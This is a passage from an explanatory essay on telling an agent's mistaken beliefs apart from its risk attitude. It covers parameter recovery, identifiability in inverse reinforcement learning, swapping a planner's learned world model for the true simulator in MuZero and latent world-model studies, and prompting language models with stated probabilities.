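| 90% | 99.7% | 95% | 90% | 95% |

The players' best bets are the same at every split. The fitted formula would separate the players by how often they picked the majority colour, which we have seen is a poor measure of belief.

Changing the score is a better way to tell them apart. With 1,000 points and a 60% chance, the distorted player still bets 50%, while the accurate player bets only 25%. The researchers multiplied the scores by five and ten, and the pattern of bets stayed the same. But they tested only GPT-4o, whose estimated ρ is so high that the formula predicts almost no change. Testing o4-mini or DeepSeek-R1 would have been more useful.

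Researchers can find out whether a formula separates its parameters by testing it on simulated players, a procedure called parameter recovery:

1. Invent players with known values of distortion, risk aversion and consistency, covering the range of the published estimates.
2. Simulate their choices over the same 64 rounds.
3. Fit the formula to those choices and compare the estimates with the known values.
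4. Repeat this with players that the formula cannot represent, such as one that knows the odds, always picks the majority colour and always bets 25%.

If a player with high distortion and a player with low ρ produce the same estimates, we cannot tell from the published figures which kind of player a language model is. If the player in the last step gets a high distortion estimate, the same result for a language model is not evidence of a wrong belief.

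The researchers report that their fits converged, meaning that repeated runs of the fitting program produced similar estimates. Convergence is necessary, but repeated runs can all produce the same wrong estimate. A formula that allowed for both correct beliefs and reliable choices would need separate parameters for the player's belief and for how consistently the player picks a colour.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

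Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they infer an agent's goals by looking for a reward function that would explain a series of its actions. Economists developed a similar method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) review both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and explain that in each, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

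Inverse reinforcement learning and economics both often use the softmax rule, but they can interpret it differently. In inverse reinforcement learning, it commonly describes an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. In the economic version, the agent always takes the action it considers best, and its behaviour looks random only because it has information the analyst lacks. If an agent refuses a good bet one time in five, the refusals might therefore be mistakes, or sensible responses to something missing from the data.

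How much this matters depends on how the analyst will use the result. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved route recommendations by 16% to 24%. Such recommendations can be good even if the inferred preferences are slightly wrong. Another project estimated Danish drivers' preferences to predict the effects of cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol. Denmark had little experience of such changes, so the forecast depended much more on getting the preferences right.

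Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They study agents that act optimally, agents that follow a softmax rule, and agents that trade some reward for more varied behaviour. In each case, the remaining uncertainty about the reward does no harm if the analyst uses the inferred reward in the environment where the agent was observed, but it may fail in a new environment.

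Suppose a delivery robot can take an icy shortcut or a longer road, and the true chance of crashing on the ice is 1%. The robot takes the road if that adds less than 10 minutes, and otherwise takes the shortcut. So its believed chance of a crash, times the delay it would accept to avoid a certain crash, must equal 10 minutes. The table shows two robots that fit this description.

| Robot | Believed chance of a crash | Cost of a crash | Longest detour accepted | Longest detour if crashes cost 50 minutes less | Longest detour if it learns the true chance |
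|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimates the danger | 10% | 100 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Counts a crash heavily | 1% | 1,000 minutes | 10 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 10 minutes |

An analyst who assumes that both robots know the true chance of a crash will conclude that both consider a crash as bad as a 1,000-minute delay. For the robot that overestimates the danger, this figure is ten times too high. The mistake does not affect predictions about the original shortcut until the robot learns the true chance.

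This is an example of misspecification, meaning that the analyst's model of the agent is wrong. Skalse and Abate find that even small mistakes about the environment's transition probabilities, or about how much the agent discounts future rewards, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent finds one point now as good as some larger reward 100 steps later. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, the later reward must be worth about 2.7 points. An analyst who assumes 5% per step will infer about 169 points.

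Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that shows why it is difficult to learn both the agent's goals and its mistakes from the same behaviour. If a program looks for the simplest combination of reward and decision-making that fits the behaviour, it will always find some useless explanations that fit just as well. For example, it could conclude that the robot is perfectly rational and gets a reward for taking whichever route it takes.

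The analyst therefore has to assume something about the agent or observe it in more than one environment. Skalse and Abate note that Cao and colleagues had already shown how combining several environments can narrow down the reward. In the robot example, a faster repair service that cut the delay after a crash by 50 minutes would be enough to tell the two robots apart. The robot that overestimates the danger would then accept a detour of only 5 minutes, while the other would accept 9.5. This still assumes that each robot believes repairs will be faster and values a minute the same whether or not it has crashed.

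## Planning agents: replacing the learned model with the true environment

An analyst can't tell from the delivery robot's route whether it overestimates the chance of crashing on the ice or weighs a crash very heavily. But some agents plan with a learned model of their environment, which the analyst can replace. If the robot is one of them, she can swap its learned crash probability for the true 1% and change nothing else. If it then takes the shortcut, the wrong probability was keeping it on the road.

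Researchers in reinforcement learning already make such exchanges, mainly to find out what limits an agent's performance.

### How a planning agent chooses

The learned model, or world model, predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an action. A planner uses it to simulate many sequences of actions and scores each one with an objective. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the resulting state. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative. It warns that confusing them makes it hard to tell whether a failure came from wrong predictions, a wrong objective or a poor search.

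Most planners maximize the average total reward. A risk-sensitive planner may instead maximize the average of the worst outcomes, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Suppose a gamble pays 10 half the time and otherwise nothing, and the planner averages only the worst 80% of outcomes. In 100 typical runs, the worst 80 are the 50 that pay nothing and 30 of those that pay 10. Their average is 3.75, so the planner prefers a sure 4, although the gamble pays 5 on average.

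The same number comes from distorting the probabilities. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) uses an equivalent definition of CVaR, which for payoffs reads:

CVaR(Z) = the lowest value of E[ξ × Z], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here Z is the payoff, α is the share of outcomes that count, and ξ multiplies the probability of each outcome. With α at 0.8, the chance of getting nothing can grow by a factor of at most 1.25, from 50% to 62.5%. That leaves a 37.5% chance of getting 10, so the expected payoff is 3.75.

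The caution of a planner that maximizes CVaR therefore also protects it against errors in its model, as *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. But a cautious planner with the correct probability assigns this gamble exactly the same value as a risk-neutral planner that believes the chance is 37.5%.

Replacing the learned model with the true environment distinguishes the two planners. With the true probability of 50%, the risk-neutral planner values the gamble at 5 and takes it. The cautious planner's model already had the probability at 50%, so it still refuses.

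### The procedure

1. Freeze everything the agent has learned, and fix its objective and its search budget, meaning how many action sequences it may simulate.
2. Record its choices in a set of situations with the learned model.
3. Replace the learned transition and reward probabilities with the true ones, and record its choices in the same situations.
4. Repeat both recordings with an objective that counts only the average reward.
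5. Repeat everything with a larger search budget.

If a choice changes when the analyst replaces the learned model with the true environment, she attributes it to the agent's beliefs. If a bad choice persists, she considers the agent's risk attitude and the planner's limits. Improvement under the average-reward objective suggests that risk attitude was the cause, while improvement with more search suggests that the planner was.

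Comparing choices is better than comparing total scores, because an agent might start taking a good gamble and also start making a new mistake elsewhere, leaving its score unchanged.

Even in this simple form, the procedure can attribute too much of an agent's choice to its beliefs, because substituting the true model removes the agent's uncertainty as well as its errors. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) applies a single CVaR objective both to chance and to the agent's uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose such an agent must decide whether to play a gamble twice, for 10 per win. It thinks the chance of winning each play is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Its average estimate is 50%, which is correct.

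With its learned model, the agent expects to lose both plays 34% of the time, because losing the first would suggest that the gamble is a bad one. If it averages only the worst half of outcomes, it values the two plays at 3.2 and prefers a sure 4. When it knows that the chance of winning each play is 50%, the probability of losing both falls to 25% and the value rises to 5, so it plays. Replacing the learned model with the true one changed the agent's choice, even though the learned model's average probability of winning was correct. A risk-neutral agent would have valued the two plays at 10 with either model.

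### When correcting one fault changes nothing

Suppose a safe option pays 4 points and a risky one pays 10 with a true probability of 0.5, and nothing otherwise. An agent believes the probability is 0.35 and has square-root utility. The safe option gives it a utility of 2 and the risky one an expected utility of 0.35 × √10, or about 1.11, so it chooses the safe option. Gambling would earn 1 point more on average, so it is the optimal policy for maximizing expected points.

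If the analyst corrects only the probability, the gamble's utility rises to 1.58, still below 2. If she corrects only the risk attitude, so that the agent maximizes its average payoff, it values the gamble at 3.5, still below 4.

| Model | Square-root utility | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Learned (0.35) | Plays safe, earns 4 | Plays safe, earns 4 |
| True (0.50) | Plays safe, earns 4 | Gambles, earns 5 on average |

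An analyst who first replaces the model sees no improvement. She then changes the utility function, gains 1 point, and attributes the whole loss to risk attitude. If she had changed the utility function first, she would have attributed the whole loss to belief.

One remedy is to average over the two orders, which gives each fault half a point. This average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, treats both faults alike and always adds up to the total loss, but it can mislead anyone who wants to repair the agent. Suppose instead that the true probability is 0.7 and the agent believes 0.45. It still chooses the safe option and now loses 3 points on average. Either correction is enough to make it choose the gamble, which has a utility of 2.21 with the true probability and an average value of 4.5 with the learned one. Whichever fault the analyst corrects first is therefore credited with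 the whole loss, and averaging over the orders again splits it evenly. Because the split is even in both cases, a developer needs the four results in the table to see that the first case requires both repairs and the second requires only one.

The analyst can also measure how far the agent is from changing its choice. With square-root utility, the agent needs a 63% chance of winning, or odds of 1.72, to switch. It believes the odds are 0.54, so its believed odds would have to be 3.2 times as high. Correcting the belief multiplies those odds by 1.9, and correcting the risk attitude lowers the odds it needs by a factor of 2.6. Neither correction reaches 3.2 alone, but together they give a factor of 4.8. The factors are the same whichever correction is made first, but they apply only to a gamble with two outcomes.

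Changing the safe payment is even easier. If it were 2 instead of 4, the agent would refuse the gamble when planning with its learned model and accept it when planning with the true one. This would show the effect of its belief without changing its attitude to risk.

### MuZero and the rules of Go

DeepMind's program AlphaZero played Go by searching possible moves with an exact simulator of the rules. Its successor, MuZero, searched with a learned model instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) compared the two at different search times. Both had trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, and MuZero still matched AlphaZero when each had up to 10 seconds.

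This is good evidence that a learned model can support a deep search, but the researchers did not swap models within one agent. They trained AlphaZero and MuZero separately, with different neural networks, so a better estimate of who was winning could have made up for a worse model of the rules.

Go is also a poor test of risk attitude. A game ends in a win or a loss, so curved utility can't affect a player's choices, just as it can't when a scoring rule's rewards are chances of winning one fixed prize. Go also has no chance events. In Atari video games, MuZero's scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that its model was less accurate there than in Go.

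### Exchanging the model inside a trained agent

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained MuZero agents on seven tasks, including video games, simulated robots and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They then let each agent search with either its learned model or the real simulator.

The agents' usual level is their score with the learned model at the budget used in training, which was 10 to 50 simulations per move. With the simulator and 25, 125 or 625 simulations, they scored a median of only about 2 percentage points above that level. With the learned model and 625 simulations, they scored a median of 4.7 points below it. The true model therefore seems to help more when the agent searches further, presumably because small errors in the learned model build up over long simulated sequences.

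The largest gain was in Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled. But the simulator contained information the player can't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible, so Hamrick and colleagues warn that this gain may be exaggerated.

Hamrick and colleagues also showed that an agent can choose badly even with a perfect model. MuZero's search normally concentrates on actions to which its policy network, which suggests moves, gives high probability. It judges the positions it reaches with a value network, which estimates future reward. When they replaced this search with one that tries every action in turn, performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, the agent could try each one and pick the result with the highest estimated value, yet it did much worse than when it followed the policy network without any search. The simulator's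 predictions were exact, so the fault lay in the value estimates, which were probably least accurate for actions the agent seldom took.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, compared the learned model with the true one without using the value network. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. In the search, they replaced the value network's estimates with random simulated play. They made the comparison both with and without the policy network guiding the search.

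Without guidance, search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two tasks. With guidance, it improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search with the true model did. It gave no improvement in Breakout. A separate measurement found that the learned model's errors were larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to take. This suggests that guidance helped because the policy network kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

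These results are an example of the order problem. Except in Breakout, removing the guidance did more harm with the learned model than with the true one, so switching to the true model helped more without guidance than with it. The share of a failure that an analyst attributes to the learned model would therefore depend on whether she removed the guidance before or after switching models.

### Planning from camera images

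More recent world models predict what a camera will see after an action, usually in a compressed form called a latent state. The planner scores a sequence of actions by how close the predicted final state is to the goal. To find a good sequence, it often uses the cross-entropy method, which draws random sequences, keeps those with the best scores, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats.

In three tasks, researchers replaced only the learned model's predictions with those of the true simulator. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) made this replacement in Two-Room, where the agent must pass through a doorway, and in OGBench-Cube, where it pushes a block to a target. *Modeling What Changes* (2026) made it in a task where a planner had to push one of three objects to a goal.

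| Task | Success with the learned model | Success with the true simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% |
| OGBench-Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% |
| Pushing one of three objects | 0% | 100% |

In the last task, wrong predictions explain the whole failure. One of the two learned models predicted that objects would move 5 to 10 centimetres without anything touching them. The model made these errors in situations that the planner considered but that were unlike the training data. The researchers then retrained both models on more varied data. One reached 23% success, which was not reliably better than the 15% achieved by random actions, and the other stayed at zero.

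In Two-Room, using the true simulator did not improve success. There were about 13 fewer successes in 600 attempts, which could be chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to the search. In 86 of the 87 failures with the true simulator, neither of the two searches they recorded contained an action sequence that reached the goal. The same was true of 127 of the 139 failures in OGBench-Cube. When they started the search from a similar human or robot demonstration and also changed the score, success with the learned model rose to 99.2% in Two-Room and 94.7% in OGBench-Cube.

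But the score itself may have been the problem. When a recorded search contained successful sequences, they made up about 93% to 95% of it, which suggests that Gao and colleagues counted them after the search had narrowed. A misleading score could have steered the search away from the goal before then. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) supports this explanation. It replaces the straight-line distance to the goal with one that roughly follows the routes between states. With the true simulator, the new score raised success by 16 to 81 percentage points in eight of nine settings. With the old score, the true simulator lowered success in Two-Room by 5 to 8 points, though the test used only 100 start-goal pairs.

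Both groups therefore agree that better predictions do not fix the failures in Two-Room, but they disagree about what would. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) addresses this by classifying each failure separately and testing which remedy fixes it, instead of dividing up an average loss. In the procedure above, an agent can thus keep making a bad choice after the true environment replaces its learned model, for reasons unrelated to risk.

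A learned model's average error does not reliably predict its effect on an agent's choices. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), one learned model had about eight times the squared prediction error of another, yet for all four kinds of planner tested, performance with the two models was equally good by the researchers' statistical test. An error affects a choice only if it changes which action looks best. For example, a risk-neutral agent that mistakes a 50% chance of winning 10 for a 45% chance still prefers the gamble to a sure 4.

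None of the experiments that replaced the learned model with a true simulator compared a cautious objective with a neutral one. They show that this replacement can separate wrong predictions from other faults, but no one has yet used it to measure an agent's risk attitude.

### Hidden states that do not match real ones

To correct the robot's estimate of the probability of a crash, an analyst has to find that estimate in its model. MuZero's model may not contain one. It is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves, so its hidden states need not correspond to real states of the environment.

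The analyst can bypass the learned model by running the real simulator and converting the resulting image to a latent state with the agent's own encoder. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* uses this method. The method corrects the predictions but keeps any encoder mistakes. If the encoder gives ice and wet tarmac the same latent state, the robot will still treat them alike, and the analyst may mistake this false belief for a risk preference.

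Replacing the learned model with the true environment can also give the planner the range of possible outcomes, which the learned model left out. MuZero's original model predicts a single next state and reward for each action. Suppose a gamble pays 10 or nothing, and the agent believes the probability of winning is 0.35. The model's best single prediction is then the average reward, 3.5. A planner with square-root utility would treat this as a sure 3.5 and prefer it to a safe payment of 3. In the true simulator, the gamble pays 10 or nothing with even chances, so its expected utility is 1.58, compared with 1.73 for the safe payment, and the agent refuses it. The true probability of winning is higher than the agent believed, yet correcting the model makes the agent more cautious because its risk attitude now affects the choice.

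### Old beliefs in the value network and a simulator that knows too much

A planner can rarely simulate a task to its end. It looks some steps ahead and uses a value network to estimate the rest, so an old belief can remain in that network after the analyst replaces the model. Suppose a risk-neutral agent that looks only two steps ahead can take a safe 4 now or walk three steps to a gamble that yields 10 or nothing. In training it happened to win the gamble 35% of the time, so its value network estimates the gamble at 3.5. Switching to the true model changes nothing within those two steps, so the agent still takes the safe 4. An analyst who knew only that the switch had made no difference might call the agent risk averse.

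She could extend the search until it includes the gamble. If that takes too much computing, she could estimate the value of positions by random play, as He and colleagues did, but this undervalues any position that needs skill. Or she could retrain the value network in the true environment with the objective unchanged. The retrained agent might differ from the original in other ways, so she would need to retrain a second copy with the learned model for comparison.

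A simulator can also give the agent knowledge it should not have, as in Ms. Pacman. The worst case is a copy that includes the state of the random number generator, which would let the planner foresee every draw. It would gamble whenever it was about to win 10 and otherwise take the safe 4, for an average of 7. The optimal policy averages only 5 because it uses the true probabilities without knowing the next draw. The analyst should therefore make the simulator draw afresh each time, and replace anything the agent can't see with a random value consistent with what it has seen.

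### Agents without a model to take out

Many agents have no separate model of the environment. A network trained only to pick actions may act as if the ice were dangerous, but its caution could come from a high estimate of the risk or from a large penalty during training. The same weights would store both, so the analyst can't replace one without changing the other. She could train new copies in environments with different crash rates and penalties. This would show how training produces caution, but it wouldn't identify the cause in the agent she already has.

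Language models present the same difficulty. The nearest substitute for replacing the learned model with the true environment is to put the true probability in the prompt or offer the language model a simulator.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models that process text and images four interactive tasks, including Sokoban and moving an object with a robot arm. Before acting, a model could try an action in a simulator that exactly copied the environment. Most models did worse on average with the simulator available than without it, but the GPT-5 family was the exception. The paper also tested models on questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Across both kinds of task, some models used the simulator less than 1% of the time. Models also misused about 15% of the predictions they received.

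These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may use such a tool better. A planner like MuZero runs every simulated action through its model, so replacing the model changes all its predictions. A language model, however, may still never open the simulator, and if it then refuses a gamble as before, the analyst can't tell from the refusal whether its original belief was right. Qian and colleagues also tested a version that told models to simulate each action first. This addresses models that ignore the tool, but not those that misread the result.

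A single simulator run also shows an outcome rather than a probability. For an even gamble between 10 and nothing, it shows one or the other. A model that treats this result as a forecast will change its choice for the wrong reason. To estimate the probability, the model would have to run the gamble many times and count the results, and some models count poorly.

### Stating the model's own probability as a control

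Putting the true probability in the prompt avoids the counting, provided the model accepts the figure. But any number in a prompt may lead a model to calculate when it would otherwise have answered from habit, so its choice might change even if its belief was already correct.

A researcher can control for this by also stating the model's own estimate. Suppose a model says in a separate conversation that the gamble has a 35% chance of paying 10, when the true chance is 50%. The researcher offers it the gamble or a sure 4 many times with each of three prompts:

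| Probability in the prompt | Share of trials in which the model gambles (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The model's own estimate, 35% | 30% |
| The true probability, 50% | 75% |

The prompt that produced the rise from 10% to 30% only repeated what the model had said, so the rise did not come from better information. It may come from the wording, or from a difference between the probability the model reports and the one it acts on. The further rise to 75% came from changing the stated probability while keeping the wording the same. A researcher who compared only the first and last prompts would have attributed all 65 percentage points to a wrong belief.

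The order problem applies here too, because a model that is both pessimistic and risk averse might refuse with all three prompts. The researcher would then repeat the prompts with an added instruction to maximize the average payoff, which fills in the other half of the table of corrections. But this instruction is a weaker intervention than changing the objective in a planner's code, because the model may follow it only partly.

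Other beliefs can still vary. The model may doubt that it will receive the payoff, or expect a failure to have consequences that aren't in the prompt. In a longer task, its chance of success also depends on its own later actions. For example, the true probability that a coding agent will finish a program depends partly on the agent, and the researcher can learn it only by letting the agent try many times.

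To replace only the probability estimates, a developer can have a separate program with a stated objective make the choice, much like the program that withheld doubtful exam answers. The developer could then swap the language model's estimates for true probabilities and know that nothing else had changed. The result would describe how the program chooses using the model's estimates, and the language model might choose differently by itself.
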